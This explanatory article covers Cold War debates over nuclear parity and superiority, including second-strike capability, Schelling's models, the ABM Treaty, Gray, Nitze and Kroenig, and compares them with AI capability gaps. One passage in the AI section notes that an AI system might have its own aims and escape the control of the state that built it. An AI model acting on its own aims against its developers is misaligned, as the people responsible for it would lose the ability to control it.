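# Nuclear parity and superiority as analogies for gaps in AI capability

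## What did nuclear parity and superiority mean, and why are AI leads compared with them?

Cold War strategists used the terms nuclear parity and nuclear superiority to describe the balance between the American and Soviet arsenals. Parity meant that the two were roughly equal, and superiority meant that one was larger or better than the other. For decades American officials and scholars disagreed about which made war less likely. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since compared gaps in AI capability with the nuclear balance, because the United States and China are competing over AI, which some of these writers expect to change world politics as much as the bomb did, and because one country might pull well ahead.

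### The vocabulary of the nuclear balance

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. In the late 1950s, for example, American planners worried about a surprise Soviet missile attack on American bomber bases. US defense secretary Robert McNamara pointed out in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) that the phrase "first-strike capability" is ambiguous. It could mean simply the ability to fire first, but strategists normally mean the ability to destroy the other side's means of retaliation.

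Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Missile submarines are the usual example. In 1967 the United States had 41 of them with 656 launchers, and most were under the sea at any given time. McNamara called the American version of this capability "assured destruction". American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons of about a megaton each, and he said that 400 such weapons, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry.

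That calculation concerns attacks on cities and factories, which strategists call countervalue targeting. Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons and command systems. McNamara himself had proposed it in his "No Cities" speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, saying that if Moscow attacked NATO, the United States should aim its reply at Soviet military forces and spare civilians. The speech caused a furor, and he soon played the idea down. Part of its purpose survived as damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy can inflict in a nuclear war by destroying its weapons, by defenses, or both. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara named assured destruction and "damage limiting" as the two concepts around which the United States designed its forces. In the same memorandum, he gave the objection to damage limiting, which was that the Soviets seemed to see American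 forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans saw Soviet forces. A missile accurate enough to limit damage is also accurate enough to start a disarming attack, and the other side cannot know which use its owner intends.

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), both sides have a second-strike capability, so neither can attack without suffering devastation in return. By the end of the 1960s, an American president or Soviet leader who ordered an all-out attack could have expected to lose his own cities within hours.

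Nuclear superiority means having a larger or better force than a rival, whether or not that force can disarm the rival. In 1970 the United States had more than twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but Soviet retaliation could still have devastated it. Nuclear primacy is a much stronger condition, in which a first strike could destroy the rival's ability to retaliate, for example by hitting every silo, bomber and submarine before any of them fired.

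### Two meanings of parity

"Parity" can mean equal numbers of weapons or an equal ability to retaliate. A state can have either without the other, and much of the nuclear dispute comes from confusing the two. A country that matched its rival's 5,000 warheads but kept them all at a few open airfields would have parity in numbers, yet it might lose them all in the first half hour of a war. A country with 200 warheads on submarines that nobody could find would be able to devastate a rival with 5,000, even after being attacked.

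Albert Wohlstetter was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) complained that after the Soviet satellite Sputnik, Washington was trying to match or exceed Soviet weapons, as if that were the same as deterrence. One outmoded atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete bomber could destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground. Deterrence depends on the capacity to strike second, which Wohlstetter broke into six hurdles. A force must clear all six: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation.

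Wohlstetter was equally critical of the opposite mistake, the belief that numbers do not matter at all. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten old bombers could deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were in ten separate, very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving an attack by those missiles was about one in a million. Numbers therefore matter because they affect what survives an attack.

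Wohlstetter thought that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at some points in the 1960s, even though it had far more warheads than the Soviet Union when he was writing. CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which reprints estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, lists 9,822 American warheads and 869 Soviet ones for 1958, a ratio of about eleven to one.

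### The balance from 1945 to 2026

The table gives the two largest stockpiles at five dates. The American figures for 1965 to 1991 come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), and the Soviet figures come from the CNDP India table. The 1949 American figure is from Vaynman and Williams (2005), and the current estimates are from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The Soviet figures are outside estimates and may include some retired weapons, which the American figures exclude.

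| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Larger stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | about 200 | 1 | United States |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | United States, 5 to 1 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | United States, 2.2 to 1 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | 35,000 | Soviet Union, 1.8 to 1 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | Russia, 1.2 to 1 |

The American monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States then built warheads far faster than the Soviet Union, and its stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967. Histories usually say that the Soviet Union reached parity around 1970, although the warhead totals do not show it. The date makes sense if parity is measured by the ability to retaliate or by long-range missiles, which the Soviet Union was then adding quickly. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, divides the years by what each side could do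 to the other, not by warhead counts. It dates American superiority from 1962 to 1967 and mutual deterrence from 1968. It describes 1953 to 1961, when the American lead in warheads was enormous, as a "delicate balance" in which whichever side struck first might have disarmed the other.

The Soviet Union matched the United States in total warheads only in 1978, and it kept building. The world total passed 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that states have built some 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them American, Soviet or Russian. Both governments built more than they needed for retaliation. A document collection from the National Security Archive (2021) on the middle of the Cold War records that neither superpower wanted to be "inferior" and that both sought an advantage, even while officials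 described the situation as mutual deterrence. The historian Francis Gavin, in Brooks, Gavin and Arbatov's *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, observes that American leaders often seemed to act as though nuclear primacy would bring political leverage. They may have been wrong about that, but they very likely thought the balance mattered.

After the Cold War, the American and Russian arsenals shrank by more than four-fifths, and China's began to grow. Kristensen and Korda put China's stockpile at about 620 warheads in January 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired the following month without a replacement. How close China is to parity depends on what one counts. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even 1,000 Chinese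 warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile. Yet Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though most of its warheads are in storage. MAD depends on whether China could retaliate after an American first strike, which neither count establishes.

### Threats and stability

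Deterrence uses threats to keep a rival from acting, while compellence uses them to make a rival change its behavior. The crises over West Berlin, a Western outpost deep inside communist East Germany, involved both. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev practiced compellence when he demanded that Western troops leave the city. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy could not defend the city with conventional forces, so, as Gavin recounts in Brooks and colleagues, they relied on nuclear threats to deter him from carrying out his own.

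Most theorists think compellence is harder than deterrence, since the side defending what it already has usually cares more and will run greater risks. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay on recent books about nuclear competition, cites Richard Betts's warning that what one state considers an innocent deterrent may look to another like a tool of coercion. The distinction still helps in assessing claims about superiority, because a larger arsenal might prevent attacks without winning any concessions.

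"Stability" also needs a qualifier. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first in a crisis. Two states with vulnerable bombers lack it because each knows that it could lose its force by waiting, and that the other knows it faces the same risk. The danger is a preemptive attack, which a state launches because it thinks its rival is about to strike. A preventive attack is one launched because a state expects the balance to get worse, even if its rival is not planning to attack.

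Arms-race stability means that a rival's buildup creates no pressure to build more in response. At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, McNamara explained to a bemused Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, why missile defenses were destabilizing. He made the case publicly in September, warning of an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which the Soviets would respond to a heavy U.S. missile defense by adding enough offensive weapons to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

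A step that improves one kind of stability can worsen the other. A state that puts hundreds of new missiles on submarines has less reason to fire early in a crisis, which improves crisis stability. But its rival may see only the larger arsenal and order more missiles of its own, which worsens arms race stability.

### From warheads to AI

An AI capability gap is the distance between two states' best AI systems, in time, performance or usable effect. If one state's best system matches the one its rival had six months ago, the gap in time is six months. The gap in performance is the difference between their scores on the same tests. Usable effect is what armies, intelligence services and companies get out of the systems, and it can lag far behind the scores. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding for the point that technologies with broad uses, such as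 electricity, took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them at scale often mattered more than its ability to invent them.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Some fear, and others hope, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The Modern War Institute essay describes what that might involve: a capability that overrides cyber defenses, disables enemy command systems and outwits whatever the enemy has left. It quotes a report that compares sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors' position against the Aztecs. The essay treats this as one of several possibilities and says that even a powerful AI might have little immediate effect.

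People who take that possibility seriously turn to nuclear history partly because the bomb was a scientific breakthrough that forced governments to rethink war within a few years, and for a short time only one state had it. Much of the vocabulary for thinking about rival AI programs also already exists in nuclear strategy, because no other part of strategic studies has examined mutual vulnerability, escalation and sudden technical change in comparable depth.

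Parts of the comparison fit badly. American and British aircraft detected the 1949 Soviet test by collecting radioactive samples, though some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the result. Superintelligence might leave no such trace, so neither government would know who was ahead or by how much. Private companies lead AI development, and some release their models openly, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists worked in isolation under the state. Unlike a warhead, an AI system could also have its own aims. A state that wins an AI race might therefore not control what it has built, and its lead would then offer little safety.

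The analogy is weakest on retaliation. A nuclear power that falls behind in numbers can still protect itself, because a few dozen surviving warheads can destroy a few dozen cities however many the other side has. A nuclear lead over a rival able to retaliate therefore brought at most an edge in bargaining. A state that falls behind in AI has no obvious equivalent, because having the second-best system does not automatically give it a way to threaten the leader. It may have other ways to deter the leader from dominating it, including nuclear weapons, but its safety then depends on whether those deterrents survive the leader's AI.

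AI raises the same question as nuclear weapons did, whether a balance between rivals is safer than one side's lead. Anyone who favors a balance in AI has to say whether that means models of similar quality or each state's ability to stop the other from dominating it. The case for a lead has to explain how one state could get far enough ahead to be safe without giving its rival a reason to attack while it still can.

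## Why did many strategists hold that superiority stopped mattering once both sides could retaliate?

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, made an early version of the argument in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In an essay excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he argued that an aggressor who had to expect retaliation would gain little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own, so the United States first had to make sure it could retaliate. He was answering a view he said was common among intelligent people, who thought a country unable to strike first was bound to perish. They reasoned that bombs could wipe out a country's cities in a day, that no defense was in sight, and that even a large lead in aircraft and bombs gave no real security.

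By the late 1950s many people assumed this task was finished, since both sides had hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter counted Winston Churchill, George Kennan and the leaders of both American parties among those who thought the balance would hold without further effort. Brodie later credited Wohlstetter's article with the first sharp public reminder that American forces were vulnerable.

### Counting what survives

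Wohlstetter judged a force by how much of it could still strike after an attack, and the American bomber force did badly by that measure. Congressional hearings showed that the bombers flew about 31 hours a month, or four percent of the time, though many Americans believed that a third of them were in the air at all times. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and one Soviet missile costing about $16 million might destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better, which made buying more bombers a poor way to become safe.

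The Pentagon later priced weapons in the same way. In a 1966 memorandum, McNamara compared Minuteman missiles, which sat in fixed silos, with Polaris missiles on submarines. Over ten years, a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. But Polaris was cheaper when he counted only the payload that would work and survive a heavy Soviet attack, at $31.8 million per thousand pounds compared with $62 million for Minuteman.

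The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a ten percent chance of surviving (Schelling, 1980). On this account, a balance is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

### What fifty warheads can do

Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and an enemy's first strike destroys 95 percent of them. That would have been a crushing victory in any earlier kind of war, but here the state can still retaliate with the 50 warheads that remain. Analysts in McNamara's Pentagon estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million people and destroy 59 percent of its industry, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Fifty would do at least half as much damage, killing upwards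 of 18 million people, because the first warheads would go to the biggest targets.

If the fifty surviving warheads were on submarines that the attacker could not find, an attacker with another thousand warheads would have nothing to aim them at, and all fifty would still survive. If the fifty were in silos that the first salvo missed, the attacker could fire one more warhead at every silo, since it would not know which ones it had missed. With even odds per shot, 25 would survive. The defender could offset that loss by deploying 25 more warheads on submarines.

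The extra thousand would also add little as a punishment. Doubling the delivered megatons from 100 to 200 raised the estimated Soviet dead only from 15 to 21 percent of the population. The attacker also could not rely on its own forecast. If a strike expected to destroy 95 percent of the warheads destroyed only 90 percent, twice as many warheads would survive.

McNamara's projections for 1976 show how little a real lead was worth by this measure. He projected 6,931 missile warheads for the United States and between 1,083 and 1,608 for the Soviet Union, a lead of at least four to one. He expected an all-out war to kill about 100 million Americans if the Soviets struck first, and 80 million, a fifth fewer, if the United States did.

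How much retaliation was enough was always a matter of judgment. A Pentagon memorandum of December 1964 in the National Security Archive proposed a standard of 55 million Soviet dead and over two-thirds of Soviet industry destroyed. Officials later settled on 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry, partly because greater destruction cost so much more to achieve. Fifty one-megaton warheads would probably fall short of the population figure, though few leaders would consider 18 million dead acceptable. Wohlstetter was less sure, because Russia had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War and shelters could greatly reduce the number killed. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unprotected city of 900,000, but it would take about sixty if they had good shelters.

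American war plans never relied on this standard alone. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, doubted that the military ever espoused mutual assured destruction as a doctrine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. The Air Force wanted more flexible plans than destroying cities.

### The fear of being struck first

Schelling gave a reason to think that some extra weapons were dangerous, not merely a waste of money. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

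Schelling modeled this as a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, and a successful surprise attack *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. Each side has some known probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misjudgment or accident. If *P* is the rival's probability, holding back has an expected payoff of (1 − *P*) − *hP* and attacking has one of *h*(1 − *P*), so holding back is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*.

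If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, each side can tolerate a 50 percent chance that the other will attack irrationally. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, any chance above 10 percent makes striking the better choice, and the rival, who can make the same calculation, strikes too. In this model, mutual fear does not build up by degrees, as Schelling had wondered whether it might. Suspicion changes nobody's choice until it passes the threshold, at which point both sides attack.

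Neither government can do much about the other's irrationality, but both can reduce what a surprise attack would gain by hiding missiles in submarines and burying them in silos. Schelling disliked counterforce weapons because they increase that gain. A missile that can hit only cities gives its owner no reason to fire first, but one that can destroy enemy missiles is most useful before they are launched. Schelling even suggested that Americans should perhaps not want to be the only side with invulnerable submarines, because a Soviet Union confident of its own deterrent would have less reason to shoot early.

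This argument did not favor small arsenals, because a larger force can be harder to disarm. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the state starts with 200, the attacker needs just over 200. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. At low numbers, a lead of two or three to one might be enough to disarm a rival, but at high numbers it might take ten to one. Schelling concluded that an arms race does not always make the balance less stable, though he thought the example was too simple to justify an arms race.

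### Defenses and the ABM Treaty

McNamara opposed defending cities against missiles, even though it seems unaggressive, because of how he expected the Soviets to respond. The table gives his 1966 projections of American deaths if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976. The listed costs include bomber defenses and fallout shelters, and he expected the final costs to be 50 to 100 percent higher.

| American program | Cost | Deaths if the Soviets do not respond | Deaths if they do |
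|---|---|---|---|
| No missile defense | none | 100 million | 100 million |
| Light defense, 25 cities | $10.5 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Heavy defense, 50 cities | $20 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

In these projections, the Soviets responded by building 200 mobile missiles against the light defense or 650 against the heavy one. The cost depended on how many American deaths Moscow considered enough to deter Washington. If 22 million were enough, one dollar of Soviet missiles would cancel four dollars of American defense. If Moscow required 66 million, it would have to spend $1.67 for each American dollar. The offense was therefore not always cheaper, but McNamara was virtually certain that the Soviets would pay. According to *U.S. Nuclear Power*, a press report in Papers Past, he told senators in March 1967 that the country could afford a $40 billion system but that it would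 add nothing to American security.

McNamara thought Soviet planners would prepare for a different case, an American first strike. If the United States had the heavy defense and the Soviets had done nothing to counter it, such a war would kill only about five million Americans. A defense that let many missiles through in a full Soviet attack might still cope with the few left after an American strike. Soviet planners would therefore see an American missile defense, combined with accurate missiles, as preparation for a first strike.

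The same reasoning supported defenses that protected weapons. Schelling wrote that an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb was little comfort, but a defense that saved a good part of the retaliatory force might be enough to deter the attack. McNamara estimated that a limited defensive system could preserve 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles.

The Soviets, who were already building a defense around Moscow, took time to persuade. At Glassboro, President Johnson tried to convince Kosygin before McNamara made his own attempt, but Johnson got nowhere, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. McNamara did not fully get his way at home either. His September 1967 speech warned against a heavy defense but also announced a light one, directed at China.

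In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, promising not to defend their national territories against missiles. Each country could have two local sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty also banned defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. A hundred interceptors could do little against thousands of warheads, so each government had agreed to leave most of its people exposed to the other's retaliation. Defending the silos fitted the theory too, because it protected missiles needed for retaliation. Schelling (2005) had argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, that a country could improve its own military posture by collaborating with its enemies. The United States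 withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### The nuclear revolution

In *Why nuclear superiority doesn't matter*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1979) defended "assured destruction" against "flexible response", a policy of preparing limited nuclear options for many kinds of conflict. Supporters of flexible response wanted an advantage at each level of fighting. Jervis replied that they misunderstood deterrence. Military advantage used to matter, he argued, because the stronger side could protect itself by winning. Once both sides had second-strike capability, the stronger side could still lose its cities at any point in a war, and the fear of that made deterrence fairly easy.

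Scholars built these ideas into the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that mutual second-strike capability changes world politics because it makes military victory impossible. The review essay *Just Like Yesterday?* explains that, under this theory, major war between such states should become unlikely, and allies and strategic territory should matter less. Arms races and preventive attacks should become pointless because a rival's growth would no longer threaten a state's survival. Crises should become rare because a state that challenges the status quo should expect to fail.

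The theory's prediction about major war has held up far better than its other predictions. Its recent critics treat the superpowers' continued competition for weapons, allies and territory as its main failure, but they still concede that nuclear weapons make major war less likely. Some officials changed their minds about superiority. Henry Kissinger dismissed strategic superiority as meaningless after arms talks in Moscow in 1974, but by 1979 he thought that American superiority had been valuable and that a Soviet lead would be worrying (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024).

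The argument still has defenders. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) hold that deterrence requires only a secure second-strike capability, which they call "sufficiency". They argue that weapons beyond that signal offensive intent and invite countermeasures.

### Small wars, allies and mistakes

Mutual vulnerability might make small wars safer to start. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem in 1965, and scholars call it the stability-instability paradox. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, a state might seize a neighbor's border province, expecting the neighbor to give up the province rather than risk its own cities.

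The usual reply, drawn from Schelling's work, is that governments do not fully control what happens in a war. Officials disagree, information is wrong, people panic, and a commander may act on delegated authority. A small war therefore carries some risk of a nuclear one even when both governments want to avoid it. Brodie, quoted in the Virginia Quarterly Review, wrote that deterrence works well partly because of "the lurking fear" that it might fail in a great crisis. This is a good answer, but it implies that a nuclear balance with no risk of escalation would not discourage small wars. States can also deliberately raise the risk to make a rival back down, and war becomes more likely if both do so at once.

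Protecting allies is a harder problem for the theory. Few people doubt that a country would retaliate for its own destruction, but it is much less obvious that the United States would "trade Boston for Berlin", as Preble and Ruiz put it. They acknowledge that American strategy never fully solved this problem, and they limit their case to deterring nuclear attacks on the homeland. That leaves out American guarantees to NATO, Japan and South Korea, where advocates of superiority think it matters most. Matthew Kroenig, the most prominent of them, argues that a state with less to lose in a nuclear war can run greater risks in a crisis.

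Schelling thought a threat on behalf of an ally could work even if it was not certain to be carried out. American troops in Europe would be in the fighting from the start, and neither side could be sure that the United States would then be able to stay out of a larger war. McNamara's figures also count against superiority as a way to make the threat believable. A president unwilling to lose 100 million Americans for Berlin would hardly become willing at 80 million. Superiority that cut the losses to five million would have made the threat far more believable, but the Soviets would have had every reason to prevent that.

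Finally, the theory seems to need leaders who never make a mistake. Jervis named two main objections to assured destruction, that it lacks credibility and that its failure would be catastrophic. Schelling answered that survivable forces make mistakes less dangerous, because a government that knows its missiles will outlast an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is real. The introduction to Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* compares the situation without such forces to a match in a fireworks factory. One side's superiority increases the danger if the other side fears that it could lose its whole force in minutes. But Wohlstetter warned that scattering weapons and decentralizing control over them to help them survive would make accidents more likely, and nobody could reliably call back a missile after launch.

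### What mutual vulnerability depends on

The argument holds only under four conditions:

- Enough retaliatory weapons must survive a first strike, along with someone to order their use and a way to pass on the order. Wohlstetter thought that submarines did well at surviving and badly at communicating. Since 2006 some scholars have questioned whether all nuclear powers still meet this condition.
- No defense can stop the weapons that survive. A shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop fifty warheads, so the test is how it performs against a damaged force.
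- The victim must be able to tell who attacked. Schelling cites the work of Arthur Lee Burns on how a mischievous third party could provoke a war between two others with an act of uncertain authorship. An attacker who expects to remain unidentified has little reason to fear retaliation.
- Leaders on both sides must know that an attack would bring ruinous retaliation. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis warns that deterrence can misfire when the two sides disagree about how much harm would follow or how likely it is. A hidden force that the rival has never heard of will not deter it, and a leader who wrongly believes that he can disarm his enemy may try.

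## Why did others hold that superiority deters better?

Mutual vulnerability made it doubtful that the United States would start a nuclear war to save West Germany or Japan. Supporters of superiority made three separate arguments that a stronger force would deter better. Colin Gray and Keith Payne held that American threats on behalf of allies would be believable only if the United States could survive carrying them out. Paul Nitze warned that Soviet leaders who thought they were ahead would take more risks. Decades later, Matthew Kroenig argued that the side that would lose less in a nuclear war can hold out longer in a crisis. These arguments call for different amounts of superiority, and an objection to one may not affect the others.

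### Threats on behalf of allies

NATO had weaker conventional forces in Europe than the Soviet Union and its allies, so it relied on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first if NATO was losing. Gray, a strategist who later headed the National Institute for Public Policy, said in a 1977 discussion at Los Alamos that it was unreasonable to expect every future American government to run the risks of carrying out this threat "on behalf of foreigners abroad". The institute's *From the Archive* (2024) excerpts the discussion.

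Gray and Payne (1980), in *Victory is Possible*, proposed that the United States plan to defeat the Soviet Union while keeping its own losses low enough to recover. They complained that so many people in Washington considered nuclear war unsurvivable that the belief was becoming self-fulfilling, because a government that expects nobody to survive will not build the defenses that might save people.

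The argument depends on how many deaths the United States could suffer and still recover. Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* takes Gray's essay to mean up to 100 million, but Gray also argued that the toll could be as low as 20 million. McNamara had expected about 100 million American deaths with no missile defense, so a plan that only limited deaths to that number would not have made American threats more believable. Gray needed a toll close to 20 million, and a decade later he no longer offered that figure.

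Gray explained in *The Idea of Strategic Superiority* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1982) how such a force would deter. Suppose the Soviet Union attacks Western Europe and NATO is losing. A president considering a nuclear strike on Soviet military targets has to ask, "Am I deterred?" If the Soviet reply would destroy the United States, the answer is probably yes, and Soviet leaders who foresee this have less reason to fear starting the war. If the United States could hold its losses to a "tolerable" level, the president could go ahead, and Soviet leaders who expected this would be less likely to attack. Gray therefore thought that real equality would paralyze NATO. He defined superiority by what American forces could do, up to winning a general war, and had little interest in counting warheads.

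Gray warned against relying on any single program to limit the damage. Besides strikes on Soviet forces, he wanted anti-submarine warfare, several layers of missile defense, air defenses, civil defense, hardened industry and preparations for recovery. These would have had to work very well together. If the Soviet Union had 5,000 warheads, fifty would still arrive even if American strikes destroyed 90 percent of them and defenses stopped 90 percent of the rest. The Pentagon estimated that fifty one-megaton warheads would kill upwards of 18 million people in the Soviet Union, close to Gray's lower figure for the United States. Gray quoted the theorist Nicholas Spykman's view that a state is secure only if it is a little stronger than its enemy, but his own plan required a much larger advantage, close to nuclear primacy.

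Such a force would also have given Soviet leaders reasons to build more weapons and to fire early, as McNamara and Schelling had warned. Beres (1983) objected in *Victory Is Not Possible* that plans for fighting a nuclear war were no more likely to deter the Soviets than the existing strategy was. This objection is stronger for attacks on the United States than for attacks on its allies, where the doubt was whether a president would act at all.

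Gray's article also describes a way to make the threat believable without superiority. NATO planned to put 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe while the Soviets were deploying a new missile, the SS-20. Gray thought NATO needed a good number of its missiles even if the Soviets gave up every SS-20, because their purpose was to make Soviet leaders expect that a large war in Europe would soon reach Soviet territory. This is close to Schelling's point about American troops in Europe.

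### A rival that thinks it is ahead

Nitze had been deputy secretary of defense and a member of the American delegation to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with Moscow. By 1976 he worried most about the throw-weight of Soviet missiles, the load they could carry toward their targets. More throw-weight lets a missile carry more warheads or larger ones. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes an article he published in *Foreign Affairs* that January. The article's charts projected an immense Soviet advantage within a decade.

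Nitze cared most about the ratio of forces after a Soviet first strike. Suppose each side has 1,000 land-based missiles with six warheads each, and two warheads aimed at a silo have a 90 percent chance of destroying the missile inside. The attacker can target every silo with 2,000 warheads, which uses up about 333 missiles. It then has 667 missiles left and the victim has about 100, a ratio of almost seven to one. Nitze feared that the Soviets would build enough of their heavy SS-18 missiles to attack the whole American Minuteman force this way.

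In Nitze's scenario, American submarines and bombers would survive. The president could use them to retaliate against Soviet cities, but the people there would already have left or taken shelter, and the Soviets would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities. Or he could surrender and save 100 million American lives. At a meeting with the presidential candidate Jimmy Carter in July 1976, Nitze cited calculations that by the mid-1980s American retaliation would kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population, or about 12 million people. The Pentagon had once set 20 to 25 percent as its standard.

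Critics including Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who became Carter's secretaries of state and defense, replied that this was a worst case that rested on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defense and American targeting. There are other reasons to doubt it. Evacuating the cities would take days, during which the United States could send more submarines to sea and disperse its bombers. Soviet leaders would also have to trust that an untried attack on a thousand silos would work, and assume that the president would not launch the Minuteman missiles before the warheads landed.

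Nitze thought it extremely unlikely that a president would surrender. He worried more about how the possibility would affect Soviet behavior in lesser disputes. The Soviets had backed down over Cuba in 1962, and he feared that the Americans would have to back down next time. He took the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as confirmation. Gray observed in *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1981) that analysts had been too quick to turn a Western "window of vulnerability" into a Soviet "window of opportunity". The evidence for that inference is thin. The Soviets had also sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when they were well behind in nuclear weapons, so the invasion of Afghanistan does not show that a better nuclear balance made them bolder.

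Nitze's main remedy was to move missiles at random among many cheap shelters. If the victim in the example had hidden its 1,000 missiles among 5,000 shelters, an attacker aiming two warheads at each shelter would have needed 10,000 warheads but had only 6,000. This protects the missiles without giving the United States a lead. In a letter to Carter in March 1977, Nitze likewise asked for cuts that would reduce the Soviet advantage in throw-weight toward parity.

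His argument is therefore mainly a case against being inferior. It supports American superiority only if the United States would not grow bolder when ahead, or if its boldness would do less harm. *The Nitze Scenario* suggests that Nitze assumed something like this, because he thought the world was more stable whenever the United States was stronger.

### Superiority and the risk of war

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, complained that scholars had never clearly explained how superiority would help a state win a crisis. His explanation starts from Schelling's idea that a state cannot believably threaten to start a ruinous war, but can believably raise the risk of one. The side willing to run more risk wins. Kroenig argued that a state that would suffer less in a war is willing to run more risk, and he tested this on 52 pairs of states in nuclear crises.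 He developed the theory further in his book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018).

A model simpler than Kroenig's shows the reasoning. A state in a crisis can back down and gain nothing, or stand firm. If it stands firm, there is a chance *p* of a war in which it loses *C*. Otherwise the rival backs down and the state wins a stake worth *V*. The expected payoff of standing firm is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, which is positive when *p* is less than *V*/(*V* + *C*), the highest chance of war the state will accept.

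| Stake (*V*) | Cost of war (*C*) | Highest acceptable chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.99% |
| 10 | 1,050 | 0.94% |
| 11 | 1,050 | 1.04% |

Suppose two states each have a stake of 10 in a crisis, and one would lose 100 in a war while the other would lose 200. If the risk of war rises slowly, the state that would lose 200 backs down at about 5 percent, while its rival would have held out until about 9 percent. The difference in damage decides the crisis even though either state would lose at least ten times its stake in a war.

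By the same formula, limiting damage as Gray proposed would raise the risk of war that a president would accept. If the harm from a war is proportional to the number of deaths, a president who would accept a 1 percent chance of losing 100 million Americans would accept a nearly 5 percent chance of losing 20 million. If the toll were 80 million, which McNamara projected for a war that the United States started, the president would accept only a 1.25 percent chance.

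Suppose that one state would lose 1,000 in a war and the other 1,050. If both have a stake of 10, their limits are almost the same. If the more vulnerable state's stake is 11, its limit is higher than its rival's, and the state with the nuclear advantage backs down first. Real stakes often differ by much more than a tenth, since a government defending its own territory may care several times as much as one trying to take it.

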